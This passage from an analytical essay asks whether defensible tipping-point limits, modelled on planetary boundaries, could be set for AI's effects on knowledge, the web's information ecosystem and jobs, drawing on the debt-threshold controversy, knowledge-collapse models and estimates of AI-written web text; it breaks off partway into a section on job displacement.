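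The fiercest argument about the planetary boundaries has been over biodiversity. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, called the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity vague and harmful. They saw no sense in treating the limit of 10 extinctions per million species a year as a tipping point. Polynesian settlers who reached Hawaii about 1,500 years ago wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate would have been exceptional for a decade. Montoya and colleagues see no reason why this should have caused a collapse elsewhere. They also warned that people may take a "safe" space as permission to do damage up to its edge. They preferred concrete targets, such as protecting 17% of the world's land, and measures such as how fast an ecosystem recovers.

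Rockström, Richardson and Steffen, three of the framework's main authors, replied soon after the critique first appeared online, in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). They wrote that they had never claimed biodiversity has a planet-wide tipping point, and that the framework assumes most of its processes have none. They added that a target of 17% could make people complacent just as easily as a boundary could.

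This answers the criticism about tipping points, but it weakens the case for the boundary. A further reply defending the framework compared a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it. If biodiversity has no known global threshold, the boundary's position needs some other justification. *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, the second letter by Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, complained that the boundary's units and measurement were still undefined. *A doubly frustrating exchange* (Rockström, Richardson and Steffen, 2018) insisted that the 2015 revision had clearly defined the boundary's two components, genetic and functional diversity.

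*Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes* (Pimm, Davies and Gittleman, 2026) continues the dispute. It examines 1,623 series of wildlife counts from Africa, where the human population has grown three-and-a-half-fold in fifty years. Almost two thirds of the series had only two to four counts, too few to be reliable. In those with seven or more, wildlife populations were on average growing or close to stable. Of the 14 best-counted species, all mammals, only the black rhino was declining in most places, because of poaching.

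These counts are good evidence against a general collapse of Africa's large mammals, but weaker evidence against the boundary, because the proposal for it did not predict such a collapse. The animals that people count regularly are also probably the ones they look after best, and Pimm and colleagues acknowledge that many species have lost much of their former range.

### The 90% debt threshold

Researchers have found thresholds in small social experiments. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked online groups of 20 to 30 people to agree on a name for a picture, then added activists who pushed for a different name. The activists failed when they made up less than about a quarter of the group and succeeded above that share, roughly as theory had predicted. But the experimenters set the rules and could repeat the game with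 new groups, which nobody can do with a whole country.

One well-documented attempt to find a threshold for whole countries concerns government debt. *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the American economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, sorted data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by government debt relative to a year's economic output. It reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when debt was above 90% of output and grew at a healthy rate in the groups with less debt. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the 90% figure when they argued for spending cuts.

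In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin redid the calculation from the original spreadsheet. They found average growth of 2.2% above the threshold, compared with Reinhart and Rogoff's −0.1%. A formula in the spreadsheet had left out five countries, and the data excluded some early years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

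Reinhart and Rogoff also gave every country in a group the same weight, however many years it had spent there. New Zealand spent one year in the high-debt group, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 years in the group, when growth averaged 2.4%. The spreadsheet error had left only seven countries in the group, so New Zealand's one year had a seventh of the weight in the average.

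| Government debt as a share of yearly output | Average growth, corrected by Herndon, Ash and Pollin |
|---|---|
| 60–90% | 3.2% |
| 90–120% | 2.4% |
| Above 120% | 1.6% |

In the corrected figures, more debt still went with slower growth, but the sudden drop was gone. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the link between debt and slower growth. The 90% figure was also the edge of a group they had chosen themselves, so a different grouping would have suggested a different threshold. The averages also don't show whether high debt causes slow growth. Slow growth can produce high debt, because output falls in a recession and governments borrow more.

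Debt and growth are among the best-measured quantities in social science, and this study covered 20 countries over more than sixty years. Data on the social effects of generative AI cover only a few years, and trust is much harder to measure than debt. An apparent AI threshold would need at least the same scrutiny before a government acted on it, with the data made public so that others can recalculate the result.

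### Early-warning signals

Some scientists hope to detect an approaching tipping point without knowing the equation behind it. They look for critical slowing down, which *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions* describes as a system taking longer and longer to recover from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. In the pasture, the half-recovery time rises from 0.9 to 18 as grazing pressure increases from 1 to 2.6.

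Slow recovery is visible in ordinary data. Each disturbance lasts longer, so today's value resembles yesterday's more closely. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. New disturbances also arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the fluctuations grow. If small disturbances fade at a rate *k*, the correlation between two measurements one unit of time apart is e^(−k), which approaches 1 as *k* approaches zero. For the pasture, this correlation rises from 0.46 at a pressure of 1 to 0.96 at a pressure of 2.6. Researchers already use such signals on social and economic systems as well as ecological ones, according to *Illusions of Criticality* (2024).

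However, the warning may come too late. As grazing pressure rises from 1 to 2.6, most of the slowing happens between 2.5 and 2.6, in about the last 6% of the increase. Fernández and Fort simulated a version of the model with many connected patches of land. Differences between patches peaked only after almost half the vegetation had gone, and fluctuations over time peaked even later. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) found that their indicators generally rose before a transition but became very uncertain close to it. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* compared several methods and found that some gave no warning or gave it too late for managers to act, so it recommends using several at once.

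Ashwin and colleagues explain that the method assumes the pressure changes much more slowly than the system recovers. This is a problem with AI, because its use can change within months, while laws and professional training take years to catch up. Rate-induced tipping might also give no such signal, because it can happen even when the system would be stable at every fixed level of pressure.

A yearly survey of public trust produces only ten numbers in a decade, far too few to distinguish a rise in autocorrelation from chance. Markets and social media provide daily data, but elections, wars and changes to a website's design also make those data fluctuate.

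Early-warning signals could still be useful for narrower systems with frequent records. A hospital that takes longer and longer to clear its waiting list after busy weeks is probably losing its ability to absorb shocks, whether or not it is near a tipping point. Managers could act on that without estimating the threshold.

### Asking experts

When there isn't enough data to estimate probabilities, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for their estimates. Climate scientists have used it for tipping points. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, collected estimates from 43 scientists on five possible changes, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. They concluded that the chance of triggering at least one of them was no lower than 16% for warming of 2–4°C and 56% for warming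 above 4°C.

Some methods of eliciting expert judgment begin with test questions whose answers are known, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. For AI's effects on society, organisers could write test questions about last year's adoption figures or court filings. But nobody has observed a society cross a threshold because of AI, so no test could show which experts are good at predicting it.

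Elicitation would be more useful for showing how much experts disagree. If labour economists placed a threshold anywhere between 20% and 80% of some measure, that range would be the zone of uncertainty, and a government would know not to rely on 50%.

### Five conditions for a limit on AI

These difficulties suggest what a limit would need before it could work for AI as the carbon dioxide boundary works for the climate.

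1. It needs a control variable that different people can measure in the same way, year after year.
2. Changes in the control variable must cause changes in the response variable. The debt study found a correlation, which is not enough.
3. It needs a baseline that people with different politics could accept. The Holocene has no obvious social equivalent, since trust in government in 1960, say, coexisted with injustices that few would want back.
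4. Its scale must match the harm. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, but courts are national or local, and a global average could hide a failure in one country.
5. The limit must not shift when people learn of it, or researchers must be able to predict how it will shift.

The last condition is specific to social systems, where people can react to a published limit. If a central bank announced that a certain bank would fail after losing 30% of its deposits, customers would rush to withdraw their money well before that point. People may also heed a warning and change course, so that the collapse never comes and the limit looks like a false alarm. Companies may redefine their products so that fewer of them count towards the limit.

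A minimum standard, like those in the Doughnut, can be set without identifying a tipping point. But a government that wanted to use such a standard to limit AI would still have to show that AI was causing the shortfall, since courts, for example, also slow down when their budgets shrink.

### Compute, adoption, tasks or speed

Compute is the easiest of the likely control variables to measure, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. But the same chips can serve good or harmful purposes, and a fixed limit on compute would allow more AI use every year as better software gets more work out of each chip. The limit would also often apply in the wrong place, since a country can rely heavily on AI that runs in data centres abroad.

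The adoption rate, the share of people or companies that use AI, is closer to everyday life, and surveys can estimate it for each country. Its main weakness is that it counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as a lawyer who drafts every document with one. It also cannot rise above 100%, even if people keep handing more work over to AI. A survey of how often people use AI, and for what, would be a better guide.

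The share of tasks that are automated is a more direct measure of that handover. It could work reasonably well for a single occupation with a stable list of tasks, such as radiology. For an entire economy, researchers would have to decide how to count tasks that people do together with AI, and how to weight a five-minute email against a day of surgery. Tasks also disappear and new ones appear, so the share could stay level while most of the work changed. A high share could be harmless where people still check the results, while even a low share could be dangerous if the automated tasks included approving police warrants.

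The speed of adoption is the change in any one of these measures over a year. It suits a technology whose effects depend on how much time people have to adjust, and it needs no ideal past society as a baseline. But speed alone can't serve as a limit, because a rise of 10 percentage points a year may be easy for advertising agencies and too fast for family courts. It is more useful to compare the speed of adoption with how quickly a particular institution can retrain its staff, rewrite its rules and check the results.

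None of the four would work as a single limit for society. The speed of adoption looks most promising as a limit for a specific institution, if someone also measures how fast that institution adapts.

### A boundary that needs no known threshold

The planetary boundary for novel entities, mainly synthetic chemicals and plastics, already makes a comparison of this kind. It had no agreed limit for more than a decade. *Towards safe and just planetary boundaries for novel entities* (Diamond, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the number of substances. More than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures are registered for use around the world, and the identity of about a third of them is not public.

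In 2022 Persson and colleagues had no known threshold to work from, but argued that humanity had crossed the planetary boundary for novel entities because companies were releasing new substances faster than anyone could assess and monitor them. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”*, objected that this showed how well society keeps up with chemicals rather than how much of them the planet can bear. That is a fair objection to calling it a planetary boundary, but the approach suits AI, where society's ability to keep up is what one would want to measure.

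The 2023 revision of the framework went further and set the limit at zero untested substances. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, consider this unattainable and undesirable, since people depend on many of these substances. A limit of zero also doesn't help a regulator decide which chemicals to deal with first. Jahnke and colleagues propose accepting some uncertainty and tracking how much of these substances industry produces, how much builds up in the environment, and how much harm the mixtures do. Production figures allow the earliest action, while measures of harm are closest to what people care about. For now, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Novel entities* uses the share of substances rigorously assessed for safety before widespread use, and considers the boundary crossed because that share is low.

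A limit for AI could start with one sector. Suppose a health regulator can properly assess 50 new AI systems a year and hospitals introduce 80. The backlog of unassessed systems then grows by 30 a year. The limit is 50 new systems a year, and setting it doesn't require knowing how many unassessed systems would make patient care break down. The regulator can raise the limit by hiring more assessors, or hospitals can introduce fewer systems.

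A simple count would treat a tool for booking appointments like one that recommends cancer treatment, so the regulator would have to sort systems by risk. Assessment can also miss the harm that matters most. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, were non-toxic and did not burn, and companies had been making them for about 40 years before two chemists identified the danger in 1974. AI could have similarly slow effects that no test before release would detect, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise. The comparison also works only if the quality of the assessments stays the same. If the regulator got through 80 systems a year by checking each one less carefully, hospitals would appear to be within the limit while patients were less safe.

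## Is there a limit to how much AI the information ecosystem can take?

A society's information ecosystem consists of the people, institutions and websites that produce, check and pass on its knowledge. There may be a limit to how much AI it can take, but nobody has found one that a government could defend. The most careful model, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a true tipping point only if people cut back very sharply on learning when they gain less from it. AI-written text is spreading quickly across the web, but estimates of its share of English pages differ threefold, and there is little evidence so far that it has made the web less accurate.

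### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's retirement plans. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own. For example, a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms but not how the disease works cannot treat it.

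People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that would help others if they posted it on a site like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. But almost all of the programmer's reward comes from the fix, so general knowledge is largely a by-product of people solving their own problems.

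In this model, AI advises people about their own situations but adds nothing to the general knowledge they share. As the advice improves, people have less reason to work things out themselves, so they contribute less to that knowledge. Each person makes better decisions today, but the shared knowledge that future decisions depend on slowly declines.

The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. Let *X* be the precision of a community's general knowledge and *Y* the precision of what one person knows about their own situation. G(X) is the chance that the general estimate is close enough to be useful. It is zero when *X* is 0, 68% when *X* is 1 and 95% when *X* is 4. In slightly simplified notation, a person's own knowledge is

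Y = Y₀ + ke + A

where *Y₀* is what the person knows without trying, *e* is effort, *k* is how much effort teaches, and *A* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The person's payoff is

bG(X) + cG(X)G(Y) − e^α/α

The first term is the value of general knowledge alone, the second is the value of having both kinds, and the third is the cost of effort. The constant α is greater than 1 and determines how quickly the cost rises. People choose the effort at which a little more would cost exactly as much as it brings in:

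ckG(X)g(Y) = e^(α−1)

Here *g* is the slope of G, which flattens as precision increases. Better advice raises *Y*, which lowers g(Y), so people make less effort. More general knowledge raises G(X) and makes effort more worthwhile. The stock of general knowledge in the next period, *X′*, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + se) + d

The term *se* is what everyone's learning adds to the stock of knowledge, and *s* is larger in communities that share knowledge well. The constant *d* represents change in the world, such as new diseases or financial products, which makes old knowledge less useful. If nobody makes any effort, the stock shrinks every period.

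### The conditions for collapse

A collapse can sustain itself only if effort responds strongly to rewards. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α−1), is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%, and its critical value is 4.

This number comes from how effort changes when little general knowledge is left. If the stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. The effort people actually make falls by a factor of 2^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, effort only halves, which is more than enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 10, effort falls to about 1/32 of its earlier level, and the stock shrinks further.

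In an invented example with an elasticity of 10, α is 1.1, *b* is 0, *c* and *Y₀* are 1, *k* is 10, *s* is 100 and *d* is 0.25.

| AI accuracy (*A*) | Lasting stock of general knowledge | Chance of getting the general question right | Stock below which knowledge collapses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.18 | 93% | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 2.98 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 2.63 | 90% | 0.17 | 0.75 |
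| 1.2 | 1.84 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0% | Any stock | 0 |

General knowledge declines as soon as AI gives any useful advice. People are still better off on average until the AI's accuracy reaches about 0.83, after which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. The tipping point is at an accuracy of about 1.28, where the stock of general knowledge drops from 1.2 to zero. Thomä and Caldecott's definition of a Silicon Boundary does not distinguish between these three points.

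The best accuracy is always below the collapse threshold. Better knowledge sharing raises both, but slowly. Once sharing is extensive, a tenfold improvement would raise the threshold in this example by only about 0.46.

If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge does not collapse at any finite accuracy. It still declines as AI becomes more accurate, and beyond some level of accuracy people are worse off. There can therefore be a best level of accuracy even without a tipping point.

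The argument for a tipping point depends on an elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate for any real group. They suggest that it is lower in professions such as medicine, where years of compulsory training guarantee a minimum of learning. The threshold of 4 also depends on how closely private and public learning are tied. If a little effort adds a lot to general knowledge, a collapse requires a higher elasticity.

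The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge no longer fits mathematics, where AI systems produce proofs that a computer can check. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss such cases, and one version of their model includes a constant inflow of AI-generated knowledge. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In another version, AI also helps people pool what they know, and their conclusion still holds unless this pooling improves very quickly.

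### A moratorium and then a cap

The policy that follows from the model has two phases. First, the government suspends AI advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of general knowledge recovers. Once the stock is large enough, the government allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level.

In the example, suppose the stock has fallen to 0.1 and AI has an accuracy of 0.8. The stock is below the dividing line of 0.17, so it will shrink to nothing. Without AI, the dividing line is 0.02, and a single period of learning would raise the stock to about 0.45. AI with an accuracy of 0.8 could then be reintroduced safely.

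The regulator would enforce the cap by adding random noise to the AI's advice, which economists call garbling. To bring an AI with an accuracy of 2 down to 0.8, the noise would need a precision of 1.33. People who made no effort would then be right about their own situation 82% of the time, instead of 92% without the noise. In medicine, some patients would get worse treatment now so that later patients could benefit from better general knowledge.

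Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this policy is the best of those that eventually settle on a constant cap, but they judge policies by their average result over an infinite future. By that standard, losses during a moratorium don't count, however long it lasts, provided it ends. A government that cared about people alive during the moratorium might reject the policy.

The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the two-phase policy as necessary in general. But in the original paper, a moratorium is unnecessary if the stock is still large enough, and there is no evidence that it has fallen too low. A much less drastic option is to improve the forums, open repositories and professional networks through which people share what they learn. In the model, this always makes people better off.

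### How much would older experts help?

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Its people are all alike and live for one period, and none of them produces general knowledge as their main activity. In real communities, experienced people write textbooks, correct errors and train apprentices, and they don't do this to solve a problem of their own. AI advice would not discourage them in the way it discourages a novice looking for an answer. The title refers to anthropological research on how women past childbearing age helped their families survive and pass on knowledge.

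In the equations, older experts would add a constant to *se*. Robbins points out that this has the same effect as the inflow of AI-generated knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues themselves consider, so the stock could no longer stay at zero.

In the example above, the objection is even stronger. Without AI, everyone's learning adds about 12 units of precision per period. If a small group of dedicated experts reliably added 0.12, or 1% of that, the tipping point would disappear, and general knowledge would decline smoothly as AI improved. If they added only 0.012, the tipping point would stay at about 1.29, but the stock of general knowledge would fall to about 0.2 instead of zero.

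They could not prevent the decline itself. With the larger contribution and an AI accuracy of 2, people would get the general question right only 58% of the time, compared with 93% without AI. The contribution may also shrink, since today's experts were once novices who had to work things out for themselves. If AI does the work through which novices learn, fewer experts will replace those who retire. Robbins's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden collapse, but it is weaker against a slow loss.

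### Three other models of collapse

Three more models use different control variables. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models an online archive to which both people and AI contribute. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human thinking, data quality and the ability of AI models. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people lose skills that they hand over to AI.

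| Model | Control variable | What can collapse | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Accuracy of personal AI advice | General knowledge | The high-knowledge state disappears |
| Nettasinghe and Zhao | Balance of human and AI contributions; strictness of moderation | Quality of the archive, human skill and AI skill | No single value; differences between simulated scenarios |
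| Wu and colleagues | Share of thinking that people hand over to AI | Human thinking and data quality | Steepest part of a curve |
| Park and colleagues | AI ability relative to human experts | Human skill | Steepest part of a curve |

In Nettasinghe and Zhao's model, AI learns from the archive, people learn from both the archive and AI, and both write new material for the archive. If AI contributes much more than people do and people learn mainly from AI, poor material produces weaker models and less skilled people, and both add more poor material. Strict moderation, which admits only accurate AI text to the archive, breaks this loop. But the simulation in which it prevents collapse also has a much milder imbalance between human and AI contributions (settings of 0.25 and 0.30, compared with 0.05 and 0.5 in the simulation that collapses), so it doesn't show that moderation alone would be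 enough.

They also fitted part of the model to Wikipedia for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the 33 months after it. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the one for AI contributions rose from almost zero to 0.96. The data were monthly counts of new pages, active editors and page views, and nobody checked which pages AI had written, so the change is not clear evidence that AI has replaced human writers. The model uses page views as a measure of demand for AI, so the fit shows mainly that new pages became more closely linked to page views and less closely to the number of editors. Changes in Wikipedia's readership or rules could have contributed to that.

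Park and colleagues used the ratio of AI scores to human experts' scores on professional tests as their control variable, *K*. They simulated 100 people who practise a skill or delegate it to AI, and raised *K* in small steps. Average human skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They placed the threshold at a *K* of about 0.85, where skill fell most steeply.

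By this measure, GPT-4 was at 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 if a lower estimate of its bar exam result is right, and GPT-4.1 was at 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were real, the world would have crossed it years ago. Park and colleagues cite worrying evidence of lost skill. Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on exams without it, and after twelve weeks of using AI, experienced endoscopists found 21% fewer precancerous growths when working without it. Each study gives only one point on a curve, though, which is enough to estimate a rate of forgetting but not to find a threshold. Students whose AI tutor gave hints without answers lost nothing, which suggests that how people use AI matters at least as much as its ability.

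### Why the steepest point may not be a tipping point

Any smooth curve that falls from a high level to a low one has a steepest point, which need not be a tipping point. In northern countries, for example, the days shorten fastest in late September and lengthen again at the same rate in spring. The overgrazed pasture, by contrast, could end up in either of two lasting states under the same pressure. To find a tipping point of this kind, researchers would have to raise the control variable, lower it again and check whether the system returns by the same path.

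The equations behind the enrichment paradox allow two lasting outcomes, one in which people keep their skills and one in which they lose them. The first disappears only when *K* reaches 1. In the simulation, however, random differences between people push some into dependence earlier, and the average falls most steeply near 0.85. The 0.85 figure therefore depends on the simulated population as well as on the underlying tipping point. It ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 under other assumptions, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

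Wu and colleagues' equations have no tipping point at all. If *u* is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, human thinking *H* changes according to

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

where *a* is the rate of learning, *b* the rate of decay and *r* outside help such as education. For every *u* above zero, this has exactly one steady state, and the other two equations also have only one. After any disturbance, the system returns to it. If *a* equals *b* and *r* is zero, *H* settles at 4 when *u* is 0.2, at 1 when *u* is 0.5 and at 0.25 when *u* is 0.8. This is a large loss, but a society could undo it by handing over less.

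They nevertheless place a critical threshold where data quality falls fastest. In these equations, quality falls faster the lower *u* is, so the steepest point is the lowest value of *u* on the chart, and charting a different range would move the threshold.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, in which an AI system learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates slowly enough, some ways of training it improve what people learn across a wide range of conditions, but if it updates too quickly, none do. Systems that learn from a single community or topic help in every case, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. The result on updating speed supports the earlier suggestion that speed may be a better control variable than quantity, although nobody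 has estimated the critical speed for a real AI service.

### How much of the web AI has written

The AI-written share of web text is the most obvious control variable outside these models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

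*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and found signs of AI in 10% of English pages in July 2026. Other researchers looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied newly published websites. The firm Graphite sampled articles, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

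| Source | What it covers | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
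| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles and lists | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. Old pages stay online, so AI's share of new text is higher than its share of all text. The total can also keep rising while AI's share of new articles stays level, which according to Graphite it has since early 2025. Pages are also hard to date. According to the Pew Research Center, only 10–15% carry a publication date, and those are not a random sample.

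But the figures of 33% and 10% both describe English pages in the same archive, one month apart. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, though Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English. The estimates probably differ mainly because Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors and weighted their sample to match the whole archive, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. If the law set a limit of 20%, whether the web exceeded it would depend on which estimate was used.

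### How detector errors change the result

AI-text detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so most of those flags were presumably false. An error of that size matters little for .com sites, where the detector now flags about 10% of pages. But on government and university sites it flags only about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from no AI text.

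AI text that the detector misses has a larger effect. Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages, including 1% of the human-written ones. If it catches 60% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%. If it catches only 30%, the same 10% implies a true share of about 31%.

Detection rates also vary by language. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, caught only 15% of AI text in a test on languages other than English, so they used it only for English pages. Detectors are less reliable on short texts too. Even after all corrections, the estimates of AI text for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9% across parts of the web, although hardly any existed then. A limit based on this measure would need a margin of several percentage points for detector error alone.

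The result is even less certain for a single text. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put their winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. A government that used detectors to enforce a limit would face many such disputes and could penalise people for writing in an unusual style.

### Contributions, trust and the ability to recognise fakes

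Contributions to shared archives are closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues worry about. They cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow since programmers began asking AI for help, and less reading and writing on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT handles well. Their model predicts this kind of behaviour. But fewer questions need not mean a loss of knowledge, since AI may be answering beginners' questions that the archive already covers. Knowledge is lost when experienced programmers stop writing up new problems, so a useful measure would count new problems solved in public, not posts.

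Surveys can measure trust in news directly, and a society might want to protect that trust. As a response variable, it could show that something had gone wrong, but not how much was due to AI, because people also lose trust after political scandals or real reporting errors. More trust isn't always better either. If fake news reports become common, people should become more sceptical, and a government that aimed only at high trust would be encouraging gullibility.

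Whether people trust the right things matters more. Researchers can test this by showing people a mixture of real and synthetic material. A good test reports separately how often people recognise real and fake items, because a single score can mislead. Someone who calls everything fake will spot every fake and, if half the items are real, will score 50% overall, the same as someone who guesses.

Such a test could warn that people can no longer rely on their own judgement, but its results would soon be out of date as AI improves. A score of 50% would not mark a breaking point, because people can still check who published a photograph. A society with reliable publishers could cope even if nobody could recognise a fake by eye.

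### Evidence that the harm is smaller than feared

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether AI text had the effects people expect. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes their main results. More AI text was associated with less varied subject matter across websites and a more positive tone. They found no statistically significant evidence that it reduced factual accuracy or variety of style. The study could have missed a small effect, and its data end in mid-2025. But about a third of new websites already contained AI text by then, so a large, widespread loss of accuracy should have been visible.

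AI text is also least common on the most connected websites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes many small businesses and personal sites, but on 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The two least connected groups account for almost four fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time in the most connected group, although it has only about 4% of the pages. People therefore see less AI text when they browse than they would if they visited all pages equally often.

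AI text appears on 5.8% of pages on government sites, 6.1% on American university sites and 29.5% on .com sites. The share is rising in all three groups, but the sites people use for official information have changed much less than the web as a whole. A limit on the average share across the web could be crossed because thousands of shops had rewritten their product descriptions with AI, or it could hold even while a few medical sites filled up with errors.

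None of this disproves a slow loss of knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people make better decisions at first, and the damage appears only after the shared stock of knowledge has run down. Accurate websites in 2025 are equally consistent with that pattern and with no damage at all, so they give no reason to set a limit at today's level of AI text.

### Could any of these measures carry a limit?

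None of the candidates could support a defensible limit for the information ecosystem as a whole today. The AI-written share is measurable in principle, but estimates vary too widely, and nobody has shown at what share the harm begins. The accuracy of personal AI advice has a clear threshold in theory, but it has no agreed unit, and the threshold depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. AI ability has a unit, but AI passed the proposed limit several years ago. Trust and the ability to recognise fakes are conditions to protect, not quantities of AI that a government could restrict.

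A limit is easier to justify for a single archive whose editors check what goes into it. Based on the equation for general knowledge, a reasonable comparison is between how fast people add reliable knowledge and how fast existing knowledge goes out of date. Nettasinghe and Zhao cite research that puts the median useful life of a clinical guideline, the written advice that doctors follow, at 5.8 years. If guidelines go out of date at a steady rate, about 11% of them need renewing each year.

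Suppose a medical body's experts can properly write or check 150 guidelines a year. They can keep about 1,330 guidelines up to date, no matter how many AI could draft. If the collection grows beyond that, some of the advice will be out of date or unchecked. Like the limit for the health regulator, this one can be set without knowing a breaking point. The medical body could raise it by using AI to find outdated passages.

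This works because someone is responsible for the collection and can refuse new material. The open web has no such editor, and most of the growth in AI text is on small sites that nobody checks.

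## Could a limit be set for effects on jobs and wages?

A government could limit how fast people lose work relative to how fast they find work again, without knowing of any breaking point. It could not yet set such a limit for AI, because nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated. The best evidence from 2026 is that employers are hiring fewer young people than before for work that AI can do. One researcher has published a formula for calculating a limit on automation, but the limit given in the paper does not follow from the formula.

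### Three familiar measures

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. Most rich countries publish it every month under the same definition, which makes it the best measured of the candidate indicators. But it leaves out people who have given up looking, and it counts a law graduate who works in a café as employed.

Hiring of young workers can fall sooner. A company that expects to need fewer people can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone, and people looking for a first job notice straight away. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that companies that stop hiring juniors also lose skills that take years to rebuild, because nobody is learning to replace the senior staff. The paper has no new data, but the same concern came up in the discussion of shared knowledge, since today's experts were once novices.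 Youth hiring also falls early in ordinary downturns, which makes it a weaker measure of AI's effects.

Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay instead of to owners as profit, interest or rent. It can reflect a loss that job counts don't. For example, if AI replaces well-paid staff and they all find worse-paid work, employment stays the same but labour's share probably falls.

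A fall in labour's share of income doesn't always make workers poorer. If total income grows from 100 to 120 and pay grows from 60 to 66, labour's share drops from 60% to 55% while workers earn 10% more. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites research showing that labour's share has fallen in most countries since the 1980s, so the decline began long before generative AI. Nobody has identified a level of labour's share at which a society stops functioning.

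### Losing work and finding it again

The most promising measure pairs the number of people who lose their jobs in a given period (the displacement rate) with the share of people out of work who find a job in that period (the re-employment rate).

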